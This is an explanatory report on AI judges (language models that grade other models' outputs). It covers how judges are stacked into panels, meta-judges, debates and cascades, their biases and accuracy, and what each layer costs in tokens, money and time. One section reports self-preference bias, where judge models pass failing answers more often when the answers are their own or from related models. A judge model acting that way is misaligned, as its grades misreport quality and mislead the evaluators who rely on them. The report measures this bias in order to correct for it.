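# Costs and benefits of layered evaluation by AI judges

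## What AI judges are and how they are stacked

An AI judge is a language model that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. Developers use judges to rank competing systems on leaderboards and, increasingly, to supply the reward signal for training new ones. A judge's output for one item is called a verdict, and it may be a score, a label or a choice between answers. Judges make mistakes, and evaluators usually respond by adding more judging, whether a second run, a second model or a review of the first verdict. Each added round is called a layer. Every layer costs money, and whether it improves accuracy enough to justify the expense depends a good deal on which mistakes the first judge makes and how the evaluator counts them.

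### One item, three formats

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a school arithmetic problem in which Benjamin buys five copies of a science-fiction novel at $20 each, three copies of a history book at $30 each and two copies of a philosophy book at $45 each. The correct total is $280. Two assistants got it wrong, one answering $115 and the other $295.

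A judge that gives scores receives instructions, the question and a single answer. Zheng and colleagues prompt the judge for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. Their prompt doesn't define what a 4 means, so one judge might give the $295 answer a 2 and another a 5 without either misreading anything. A marking scheme leaves judges less room to differ. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal writing, each judge also receives the official rubric, which lists the expected elements and the points for each.

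In the choice format, the judge sees both answers at once and returns A, B or a tie. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the bookstore item in this form. It picked the $295 answer, and in its explanation it listed the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question without showing it any answers, it got $280. GPT-4 could do the sum, but it misgraded the item because seeing the answers led it to the wrong total.

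The third format is a checklist of yes/no criteria, which the judge applies to one answer. For this item, the criteria might be that the answer gives the total as $280 and that it states the total in dollars. Both answers fail the first and pass the second. The checklist makes judging much easier here, but only because its writer has already done the sum. Zheng and colleagues got a similar effect by having GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then showing it that solution while it graded. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 3 of 20 judgments, down from 14.

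Judges also differ in how much text they generate. A reasoning judge generates a chain of reasoning before its verdict, while a decision-only judge returns only a probability for each permitted answer, such as 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A. Skipping the reasoning means a decision-only judge uses far less compute.

### Why judges replaced people, and where they go wrong

By 2023, chat assistants were giving long, open-ended answers that simple programs could not grade, and human votes were slow and expensive to collect. Zheng and colleagues gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to their 80-question benchmark, MT-Bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. This level of agreement made AI judges an attractive substitute for human voters. The same paper documented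 most of the faults that evaluators have since added layers to fix.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. When GPT-4 compared two lists of tips on Japanese business etiquette, it preferred whichever came first and each time said that list was more detailed. Stronger judges now show less of this bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that, for five text-writing judges from 2026, swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond those that change when the same comparison is repeated. For two older judges, the figures were 37 and 21. However, all eight decision-only judges in the test still had the bias, and so do some cheap text-writing models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on one set of summaries, 794 of which favored whichever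 answer came second. Verdicts that flip with the order are unreliable. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), they matched the correct answer 47–51% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 60–69% for verdicts that stayed the same.

AI judges' preference for long answers has changed over time and varies between models. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists, and two of their three judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time. The five judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested make the opposite error and mark down padded answers even when they are better. Among judges from the years between, the direction depended on the model. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that Llama 3.3 strongly favoured longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. He also found that formatting mattered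 more than position. Four of his five judges clearly favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content.

Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers or those of related models, is harder to establish because a model's own answers may really be better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this problem by using criteria that a program can check. When an answer had failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark it as a pass if the answer was their own. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this error with its own answers, though the error was rare, as it graded 97% of those criteria correctly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias on a set of medical questions.

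Judges can also give different verdicts on the same item. Evaluators usually set a judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero, hoping to get identical results each time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times over the same items at that setting. The most consistent judge changed 0.13% of its verdicts, and the least consistent changed nearly 10%. But consistency is not evidence of quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, examined 21 judges and found that the one with the worst position bias, Qwen 3 8B, was also among the most consistent.

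Averaging a judge's results over repeated runs can cancel out the random variation between them, but the three biases will mostly remain because they are systematic.

### The same item through each arrangement

The smallest layer is the order swap. The evaluator calls the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and counts a win only if both verdicts name the same answer. Otherwise the result is a tie. With a decision-only judge, the evaluator can instead average the two probabilities the judge gives an answer, which removes position bias because the average is the same whichever answer comes first. On the bookstore item, a swap would help if GPT-4 chose $295 because of its position. If the only problem was bad arithmetic, GPT-4 would give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

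Using repeated runs means sending the same prompt to the same judge several times and taking the majority answer. Soumik used three calls at slightly different temperatures. If the bad addition appears in only one run, the other two outvote it, but if it appears in two, the vote confirms it.

A panel combines several verdicts on one item by vote or average. The verdicts can come from repeated runs of one model or from different models. Using models from different developers is more promising against self-preference, because the judges are not all biased towards the same related models. For the bookstore item, one judge might choose $295 while two others do the sum correctly and call a tie, so the panel returns a tie. This works only if the judges make mistakes on different items, and models often share their errors.

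In a debate, the judges read one another's arguments and may change their verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) paired two judges for up to three rounds of rebuttal. A judge that has reached the correct total of $280 can point out the other's mistake, or it can be persuaded by a confident explanation of why the total is $295. If the judges end in agreement, the transcript looks much the same in both cases.

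A meta-judge evaluates the verdicts of other judges. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), it typically receives the question, the answers, and the first judge's verdict with its reasons. In some designs, it rates the verdict and discards it if the rating falls below a threshold. In others, it picks the best of several verdicts or writes a new one after reading them all. For the bookstore item, a meta-judge would see the faulty line of addition, which is an advantage over judging without it, but the same kind of exposure misled GPT-4 in the first place.

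In a cascade, by contrast, most items never reach the second layer. A cheap judge assesses every item, and the evaluator sets a confidence threshold. If the judge's confidence falls below it, the item is escalated to a more expensive fallback judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) covers cascades in which the first judge is Jev, a decision-only model, and the fallback is a text-writing model. If the cheap judge chose the $295 answer with probability 0.58 and the threshold were 0.8, the item would go to the fallback judge, which might catch the error. If the probability were 0.93, the wrong verdict would stand without further review.

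### Scoring the judges

Evaluators test judges and stacks of judges by comparing their verdicts with reference labels, which come from people or from a program. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match. It overstates a judge's quality when one label is much more common than the others. For example, if 90% of answers deserve a pass, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the bad answers.

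Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each side uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, which is what the judge that passes everything would get. Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement but a kappa of only 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench. Chance agreement can explain only part of that gap, although they attribute the gap to it. With the chance level of one third that they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their percentage also leaves out the items that humans called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each study treated ties.

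A cascade also needs a measure of whether the judge's confidence helps predict its mistakes. AUROC is the chance that, given one correct and one wrong verdict picked at random, the judge had higher confidence in the correct one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is no guide at all. AUROC does not measure whether the stated probabilities are accurate. On one set of questions, Solar Decide, one of the decision-only models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, had an average confidence of 90% but was right 67% of the time. An evaluator can allow for overconfidence by moving the threshold, but this doesn't help if the judge's confidence is distributed the same way across its right and wrong verdicts.

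### Right about one item, or right on average

"Reliable" has two meanings in this literature, and a judge can be reliable in one sense but not the other. The first is that the verdict on a particular answer is right, which matters when deciding whether to send that answer to a customer. The second is that the average over many items is accurate, which is enough to tell which of two systems is better, even if some verdicts are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out.

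Random errors tend to cancel out. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in Ayyagari's study, changed about 5% of its verdicts on the Arena-Hard benchmark between runs, yet the set of leading systems was the same all ten times. However, two noisier judges reshuffled their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Adding more items does not cancel out a judge's systematic errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a system is right on a share θ of items, the judge will on average pass 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) of its answers, or 0.3 + 0.6θ. A system that is right 50% of the time therefore appears to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time. The two systems stay in the correct order, but the gap between them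 shrinks, so a ranking might still be correct even if every score in it is wrong.

But this holds only if the judge makes the same errors about both systems. If a judge passes 40% of wrong answers from its own family of models and 30% from others, and two systems are each right half the time, the one from the judge's family will score five points higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges each marked student essays several times on a 1,000-point scale. Their scores correlated about equally well with human marks, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, and averaging repeated calls made each judge's score more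 stable but not more accurate.

A judge can also rank systems well even when its individual verdicts are poor. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 comparisons on which a user had already voted. Agreement on single comparisons was low throughout, with a median kappa of 0.22. Two of the judges still ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with 2 of the 36 pairs in a different order, while another judge reversed 15 pairs.

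### What human disagreement hides

The low kappa of 0.22 may not reflect badly on the judges, because each label in that study was one user's vote. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the team that runs Arena, the voting site, in which twelve judges graded 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the user's vote matched it only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a taste that users do not, or many users may vote carelessly, and we can't tell which from one vote per comparison.

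Noisy labels lower every judge's score and shrink the differences between judges. Suppose 20% of the labels in a two-way choice are wrong, independently of the judge's own errors. A judge that is right 90% of the time will then score 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 68%. An extra layer that raised accuracy by ten points would appear to have raised it by six, and a small test could fail to detect the improvement.

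The room for improvement varies greatly between datasets. Yang and colleagues estimated a human ceiling, the kappa people reach when scored against each other. On PandaLM, a set of comparisons across many subjects, the ceiling was 0.92 and the best judge reached 0.75, so a better arrangement of judges could still produce a measurable gain. On a set of technical-support answers, the ceiling was 0.56 and the best judge had already reached 0.62. Another layer might improve the verdicts there, but those labels are poorly suited to detecting the improvement.

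## How the bill grows with each layer

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than the average English word. They set one price for input, which for a judge means the instructions and the item, and a higher price for output, which includes any reasoning the judge generates before its verdict. One call costs

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

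*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) multiplies this by the number of items to get the cost of a whole evaluation. Its output term is a token budget, the most tokens a judge may generate, and the paper compares budgets of 10 and 8,192 tokens. The researchers ran small models on their own hardware, but commercial prices show how much the budget can matter. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, with an 850-token input, a 10-token verdict would cost 0.9 cents and an 8,192-token verdict 42 cents.

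Even a single judge can require many calls per item. Judging five criteria separately, in both answer orders, three times each, takes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 calls per item, or 3 million calls for 100,000 items.

Running a judge in different orders or repeating its runs multiplies the cost along with the number of calls, but splitting the criteria into separate calls raises the cost by less. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, each submission had nearly five criteria on average. The lowest cost among three text-writing judges was 16 times that of Jev, the decision-only model, when they read each rubric whole, and 29 times when they took the criteria one at a time. Nearly five times as many requests therefore raised the lowest cost by only about 80%. Separate calls repeat the submission and the instructions, but the judge generates a verdict on every criterion either way, and output is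 the expensive part.

### One reviewer per item, or several per verdict

How much a new layer adds to the bill depends on what it reviews. If one meta-judge reads all the verdicts on an item together, the layer adds one call per item instead of multiplying the number of calls. A panel of three judges takes three calls per item, a meta-judge above it brings the total to four, and a second meta-judge checking the first brings it to five.

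The number of calls multiplies with each layer only if every verdict gets its own reviewers. If k judges assess each item and k reviewers check each verdict in the layer below, three layers take k + k² + k³ calls per item. For k = 3, the total is 3 calls after one layer, 12 after two, 39 after three and 120 after four.

Two systems from 2026 avoid this kind of branching. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses three judges to look for faulty steps in long mathematical solutions and a fourth call to merge their findings, so 200 solutions require 800 calls. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges assess every case, and GPT-6 Astra settles only the cases where they disagree on at least one label. This averages between three and four calls per case, plus any retries.

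A cascade adds even less. If the cheap judge costs c₁ per item, the fallback judge costs c₂, and the cascade escalates a share e of the items, the average cost per item is

c₁ + e·c₂.

The cascade costs less than using the fallback judge alone as long as e is below 1 − c₁/c₂. If the first judge costs half as much as the fallback, the cascade saves money only when it escalates fewer than half the items. Jev was 277 times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, and with that price ratio a cascade saves money at any escalation rate up to 99.6%.

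### Why counting calls is not enough

A meta-judge call usually costs more than a first-layer call to the same model because its input is longer. The merging judge in *Reasoning Jury* repeats the original task, so its input includes the full problem and solution as well as everything the three jurors wrote.

If each layer receives all the earlier reasoning, each judge has more to read than the last. Suppose each layer has one judge, the item and its instructions take x tokens, and each judge writes r tokens. The judge in layer L then reads x + (L − 1)r tokens, and all L layers together read Lx + rL(L − 1)/2. With x = 850 and r = 300, three layers read 3,450 tokens, compared with 2,550 if each judge read only the item and its instructions. Ten layers read 22,000 instead of 8,500. The total grows with the square of the number of layers, which is faster than the number of calls but far slower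 than k + k² + k³.

Output length also varies. Reasoning models tend to generate more on hard items, which are the ones that cascades and tie-breaking judges receive. The judges in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* run at high reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra may generate up to 128,000 tokens per call. At September prices, a call that reached the limit would cost $6.40 in output alone. Few calls are likely to come near that, but a budget based only on the number of calls doesn't allow for those that do.

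Counting calls can also overstate the cost. Wang and colleagues tested a version in which the jurors debate their findings under a moderator. It took 2,173 calls for the 200 solutions, 2.7 times as many as merging, but cost only about twice as much, probably in part because the moderator never receives the problem or the solution, so its calls are short. The choice of model affected the cost far more than the number of calls did. The jurors were three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an inexpensive open-weight model, and even the debate cost 15.6% as much as one call per solution to Claude Opus 4.6.

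### A bill for 100,000 items

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured what judges cost on the same 120 judgments, a mix of comparisons and fact checks. The text-writing judges returned a verdict with probabilities and no explanation, and the reasoning models in the table below ran at low effort.

| Judge | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Median time per judgment |
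|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.042 | free | $0.044 | 0.15 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.40 | $1.60 | $0.39 | 0.55 s |
| GPT-4.1 | $2 | $8 | $1.95 | 0.58 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 | $5.04 | 3.14 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | $5.89 | 2.28 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $6.09 | 1.74 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $12.18 | 1.89 s |

List prices are a poor guide to fees. Claude Sonnet 5 has the same input price as GPT-4.1 and an output price a quarter higher, yet its fee was three times as high, probably because it generates reasoning and GPT-4.1 does not. GPT-6 Astra's list prices are five times Sonnet's, but its fee was only about twice Sonnet's.

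The estimates assume an input of 850 tokens, with an output of 75 for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-4.1 mini, because these counts would produce the two models' fees. They also assume that each verdict passed to a meta-judge takes 30 tokens, and that an explanation, where the panel writes one, adds 300. The cascade calls Jev once per item and escalates 31.5% of items, the share that Li and colleagues escalated in their main test. The bills for 100,000 items are as follows.

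| Arrangement | Calls per item | With GPT-4.1 mini | With GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | $39 | $1,218 |
| Panel of three runs | 3 | $117 | $3,655 |
| Panel plus meta-judge, verdicts only | 4 | $160 | $4,963 |
| Panel plus meta-judge, with panel explanations | 4 | $340 | $10,363 |
| Cascade from Jev to this model | 1.3 | $17 | $388 |

Jev alone would cost $4.40. The two meta-judge rows have the same number of calls, but adding explanations more than doubles the bill. With GPT-6 Astra, each extra output token per item adds $5 to the total, and each extra input token adds $1. The panel's explanations cost $4,500 to generate and another $900 for the meta-judge to process as input.

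A panel can mix models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together would cost $2,312, less than three runs of GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator might also have a strong model review a cheap panel. Three runs of GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-6 Astra as the meta-judge would cost $1,425, even without explanations, and GPT-6 Astra would account for 92% of that. Because the strong model still reads every item, this arrangement always costs more than using the strong model alone, so it is worth having only if it is more accurate than GPT-6 Astra.

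These totals depend heavily on the items being judged. GPT-6 Astra's fee averaged $7.60 per 1,000 judgments across the study's 4,850 public items. It was about $5 on HaluEval, which consists mostly of short answers to check against evidence, and about $8.50 on RewardBench, a set of ordinary comparisons. The reported totals imply a fee of roughly $24 on the remaining 350 items, which came from JudgeBench, a set of difficult problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Li and colleagues later reran 510 of the same comparisons, just over half of them from JudgeBench, at an average of $17.10, which they attribute to JudgeBench's longer inputs. A single GPT-6 Astra judge could thus cost from about $500 to $2,400 for 100,000 items.

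This variation also makes the $388 estimate for the cascade too low for a mixed workload. In the test that escalated 31.5% of comparisons, the actual cost was 41.4% of GPT-6 Astra's fee, which would be $504 here. Calling Jev in both orders accounts for less than one point of the difference. Most of it came from the cascade escalating 65% of the JudgeBench comparisons but only 25% of the RewardBench ones, which sent more of the expensive items to the fallback judge. Within each benchmark, the cost as a share of Astra's fee was within about two points of the share escalated. An evaluator should therefore set c₂ to the average cost of the items that will be escalated, which can be well above the average for all items.

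Providers' discounts for cached input and for batches of non-urgent requests can reduce all these figures.

### Time as a second cost

Extra judging takes time as well as money, and the added time depends on whether the calls can run in parallel. The members of a panel don't need one another's verdicts, so they can all start at once, and the panel finishes when its slowest member does. Long waits are therefore more common with a panel than with a single judge. Li and colleagues found that 5% of GPT-6 Astra's calls took longer than 3.86 seconds. If delays are independent, about 14% of panels of three will have at least one call that slow.

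A meta-judge has to wait for the verdicts it reviews, so its time adds to the panel's. Debate is even slower. Wang and colleagues' version averaged about 11 calls per solution. The first three ran in parallel, but most of the rest had to wait for an earlier call because each speaker responds to what came before.

A cascade is fast for the items it accepts and slightly slower than the fallback judge alone for those it escalates. When Li and colleagues ran theirs live on the 510 comparisons, the median time was 0.18 seconds for accepted items and 2.50 seconds for escalated ones. The cascade accepted slightly more than half, so the overall median was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 Astra alone. The slowest 5% took more than 4.26 seconds, almost as long as the 4.49 without the cascade. On a harder set, where the cascade escalated 89% of items, its median of 2.41 seconds was slightly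 longer than GPT-6 Astra's 2.35.

These differences matter when a verdict holds up a user or a training run. For a large offline evaluation, total running time matters more, and it isn't closely related to price. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 11 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna for about 5,000 verdicts, but both took around 15 minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost a fifth as much as Gemini and took an hour and 45 minutes. Jev finished in 29 seconds.

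### The cost of finding out whether a judge works

None of these bills includes the cost of choosing a judge. To choose one, the evaluator has to run candidates on items with reference labels, and every change of model, prompt or settings creates a new candidate to test.

In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) show how quickly the cost of judging adds up. They cite a 2024 estimate that judging one model's answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, cost about $24. At September 2026 fees, 805 judgments would cost about $10 with GPT-6 Astra and 31 cents with GPT-4.1 mini, though the length of the answers would change both figures. At any price, the cost still multiplies with the number of models and judge designs. Testing whether a judge ranks models as people do requires it to grade many models, and grading 20 would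 cost $480 per judge design at the 2024 estimate. Salinas and colleagues wanted to compare 4,480 designs, combining 7 judge models, 80 prompts, 4 temperatures and the choice of one answer order or two, which would have cost about $2.15 million.

The researchers estimate that their search cost about $2,100. They measured how often each judge agreed with human votes on individual comparisons, rather than comparing rankings. This distinguishes good judges from bad ones with fewer verdicts. They first tested all 4,480 designs on 400 comparisons, then the best 1,200 designs on 1,200, and finally the best 400 on the full set of 3,548. The search required 4.65 million verdicts, about a fifteenth of the 72 million the ranking method would have needed. The rest of the saving came from running open-weight models on local clusters. At cloud prices for the hardware, each verdict cost about a twentieth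 of a cent, compared with 3 cents in the AlpacaEval estimate.

Testing a stack of judges can be cheap or expensive, depending on how its layers interact. Testing a voting panel takes no new calls once its members' verdicts are stored. Laddha and colleagues tested all ten three-judge panels that they could form from their five best judges, which takes only five sets of verdicts because the votes can be recounted for each panel. An evaluator can also use stored verdicts to try every threshold for a cascade. Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with about 100 labelled items from the intended workload. Judging those items with Jev in both orders and with GPT-6 Astra once would cost about $1.23 at the September fees. The human labels would probably cost more than the judging.

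This shortcut doesn't work for meta-judges and debates, because their input depends on the verdicts from the layer below. Changing one member of the panel means running the upper layer again. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 labelled items and wants to test GPT-6 Astra as a meta-judge over ten different panels, with four versions of its prompt. The 40 runs would cost about $13 each, or $523 in total. If each of the five judges that make up those panels cost as much as GPT-4.1 mini, collecting all their verdicts would cost $1.95.

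## What working systems report about judge spending

People who run AI judges report the money, tokens or time they actually used, rather than estimates based on price lists. Some compare this with the resources used to produce the work under review. Reports without reference labels can show that a change reduced the resources used for judging, but not whether the verdicts stayed as good.

### Judging as a share of the whole run

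The highest share comes from a small test in *Taming Scylla* (Villmow, 2026), in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a script that prints "Hello, World!". Villmow ran seven configurations of the agent once each and had Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 score every result. The agent took 25 to 41 seconds per run and the judges took 128 to 178. Judging therefore made up 77% to 86% of the time, partly because the judges ran one after another. If they had run in parallel, each taking a third of the judging time, their share would have been about 60%.

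The judges' share of the cost is harder to establish because the $1.01 total that Villmow gives for agents and judges probably leaves the judges out. At Sonnet 4.5's prices, the agents' tokens alone cost about 94 cents. That would leave one cent per run for three judges, one of which was Opus 4.5, a more expensive model than Sonnet.

The results also don't show that three judges were worth the extra time. Their scores agreed no better than chance, which Villmow expected from so few runs on such an easy task. Every configuration got the one-line script right, so the averages had little room to vary, and all fell between 0.94 and 0.98. Villmow still argues that this stability validates using three judges, but he had no reference scores to show that their average was more accurate than Opus alone.

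Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026) report in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that judging took a far smaller share, 4% to 5% of both the tokens and the time. Their system answers questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require web browsing, code and reading files. By default, it makes three attempts at each question in parallel, and a judge scores the first two usable answers and picks the better one. If the 4% to 5% figure describes these default settings, the judge used about 3,000 tokens and 11 to 14 seconds per question, out of roughly 70,000 to 80,000 tokens and about four minutes.

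The two systems differ mainly in how much work the judges have to evaluate. Villmow's agent finished in half a minute, and three judges then examined a single line of code. Xu and colleagues' agents worked for minutes, and the judge ran only at the end. Villmow expects the agent to take most of the time on complex tasks. With his average judging time of 152 seconds, an agent would have to work for about 48 minutes before the judges' share of the total time fell to 5%, and longer if the extra work gave them more to read.

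A judge that accounts for a small share of the total cost can still have a large effect on the result. In one version of Xu and colleagues' system, the judge waited for all three attempts before choosing one. At least one attempt was right on 48.4% of medium-difficulty questions, but the chosen answer was right on only 38.7%. Doubling the spending on a judge that uses 4% of the tokens would add only 4% to the total cost, so even a modest improvement in its choices could justify the expense.

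### How Microsoft cut its judge bill

Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform for building AI applications, has an evaluation service that makes hundreds of thousands of judge calls a day. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* described three changes that reduced the cost of those calls. Two depend on differences in token prices. Output tokens cost four to six times as much as input tokens, and providers discount cached input tokens by 50% to 90%.

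Microsoft's first change was to move the item being judged to the end of the prompt. Its judge prompts used to start with short instructions, followed by the item, then the grading criteria and worked examples. A cache can reuse only the opening stretch of a prompt, up to the first character that differs from an earlier one, and Microsoft's own service requires that stretch to be at least 1,024 tokens. Because every item is different, the match ended after a few hundred tokens, and the criteria and examples were billed at full price on every call. After the change, the cached share of input from Microsoft's judging agents rose from under 1% to about 70% on a typical day, and it had stayed there for three weeks when the post appeared.

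At those discounts, caching 70% of the input cuts the input bill by 35% to 63%. If input and output each make up half the total, the whole bill falls by 18% to 32%. Caching also made calls 5% to 16% faster in a controlled test.

Changing the order of a prompt can change a judge's verdict, so Microsoft compared scores from the old and new versions. The scores matched on every row, but the test had only 38 rows, with five to seven for each of six evaluators. With so few rows, the true rate of changed scores could still be as high as about 8% overall, and a third for an evaluator with seven rows. Matching scores also don't show that either score was right.

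The second change was a more compact format for verdicts. Microsoft's rubric judges used to return verdicts in JSON, a common data format that repeats every field name for each criterion. They now use a table format called TOON, which lists the field names once. This reduced output by about 30% on the model families where Microsoft uses it.

However, a compact format can't shorten a judge's reasoning, which may be most of what the provider bills as output. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, reasoning made up 90% of the output of Gemini 3.8 Flash when it judged criteria one at a time. Shortening the rest by 30% would have cut total output by about 3%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which reasons less, the same change would have cut it by about 13%.

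The third change was to score several criteria in one call. *Evaluate More, Spend Less*, by Elshafey, Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues, describes Microsoft's tests of two such judges, one covering six measures of answer quality and the other five measures of how well an agent used its tools. A combined judge reads the full conversation once instead of once per criterion. On samples of 100 rows, combining the criteria cut input tokens by 61% to 71%, output tokens by 47% to 64% and running time by 36% to 46%. Replacing six calls with one would cut input tokens by 83% if the calls contained only the conversation. The actual saving is smaller because the combined prompt still needs the definition and rating scale of every criterion.

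Unlike the caching test, this study used data with reference labels, including 300 dialogues labeled for whether the answer was faithful to its source. Elshafey and colleagues tested nine judge models and concluded that the strongest ones kept stable quality on "several high-value dimensions". They recommend scoring criteria together by default but using separate calls for criteria that are sensitive to the workload.

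Microsoft sells the evaluation service and access to the models behind it, so it has an interest in making judging look cheap. Customers can check the token savings against their own bills, but they would need labelled data to check the quality claims.

The prices used in a cost comparison can also favour the seller's product. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, November 2026) estimates that Microsoft's new decision-only judge costs $0.12 per 1,000 calls, compared with $0.70 to $34.39 for 12 text-writing judges. Much of the gap is due to output length, since the new judge returned about 2 tokens per call and the others 170 to 440. But the estimates leave out discounts for cached input, which would have lowered the cost of the text-writing judges. Microsoft had reported a month earlier that caching covered most of the input on some of its judge traffic.

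### One criterion per call, or the whole rubric

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* independently tests combined scoring, using human labels throughout. Three text-writing judges graded the same 5,003 criteria twice, first in separate calls and then in one call for each of 1,021 submissions.

| Judge | Cost with separate calls | Cost with whole rubric | Cost multiple for separate calls | Input saved by whole rubric | Output saved by whole rubric |
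|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 | 68% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 | 66% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 | 67% | 31% |

The input savings are in the same range as Microsoft's, but the output savings are much smaller. Because output makes up more than half of each judge's bill, cutting input by two-thirds reduced the total by less than half. The cost difference also depends on the number of criteria in the rubric. For Gemini, separate calls cost 1.33 times as much on a dataset with two criteria per submission and 2.47 times as much on one with ten.

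DeepSeek's multiple is low partly because of how the calls happened to be billed. The researchers used DeepSeek through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various hosting companies, and paid 1.34 times DeepSeek's list price for the separate calls but 1.70 times for the whole-rubric calls. At list prices, the multiple would have been 1.56.

Caching lowered the relative cost of separate calls for Luna, whose provider served 80% of the input in those calls from its cache. Without caching, separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as whole-rubric ones. But the cache covered almost nothing beyond the fixed instructions, because each prompt gave the criterion before the submission, so prompts for the same submission diverged before they reached its text. In all but three of the separate calls, OpenAI gave no cache discount on the submission. It charged slightly more than the ordinary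 rate, because writing new input to the cache costs $0.25 per million tokens, compared with $0.20 for ordinary input.

The best order for a prompt therefore depends on which part is long and which part repeats. Microsoft's order suits long instructions and short items. If many calls judge one long document, putting the document before the criterion would let them share it.

Evaluators use a separate call for each criterion because a verdict on one may influence the others, as happens with human graders. In this study, the extra spending brought no consistent gain in accuracy. Across 27 comparisons (three judges on nine datasets), judging the whole rubric in one call was significantly better in two and significantly worse in two. The two methods were equivalent to within five points in 16 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive.

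Both gains came on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, where Luna's accuracy rose from 14% to 20% and Gemini's from 30% to 36%. Luna lost 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions, and Gemini lost 4.5 points on chatbot replies. After a correction for the number of comparisons, Gemini's loss was no longer significant, while Luna's remained significant under some statistical tests but not others. Without ELLIPSE, none of the three judges showed a significant overall difference between the methods. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain some of the changes.

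### Judging phone and computer agents

A trajectory is the sequence of screenshots and actions from an agent's attempt at a task on a phone or computer. The cost of judging a trajectory depends largely on how much of it the judge reads. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared judging methods on 931 phone trajectories that people had labelled as successes or failures. The table gives results with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

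| Method | Tokens per trajectory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, last screenshot only | about 1,000 | 83.8% |
| Simple judge, up to 48 small screenshots | 3,500 | 90.8% |
| A3, which checks a list of sub-goals | 18,800 | 78.1% |
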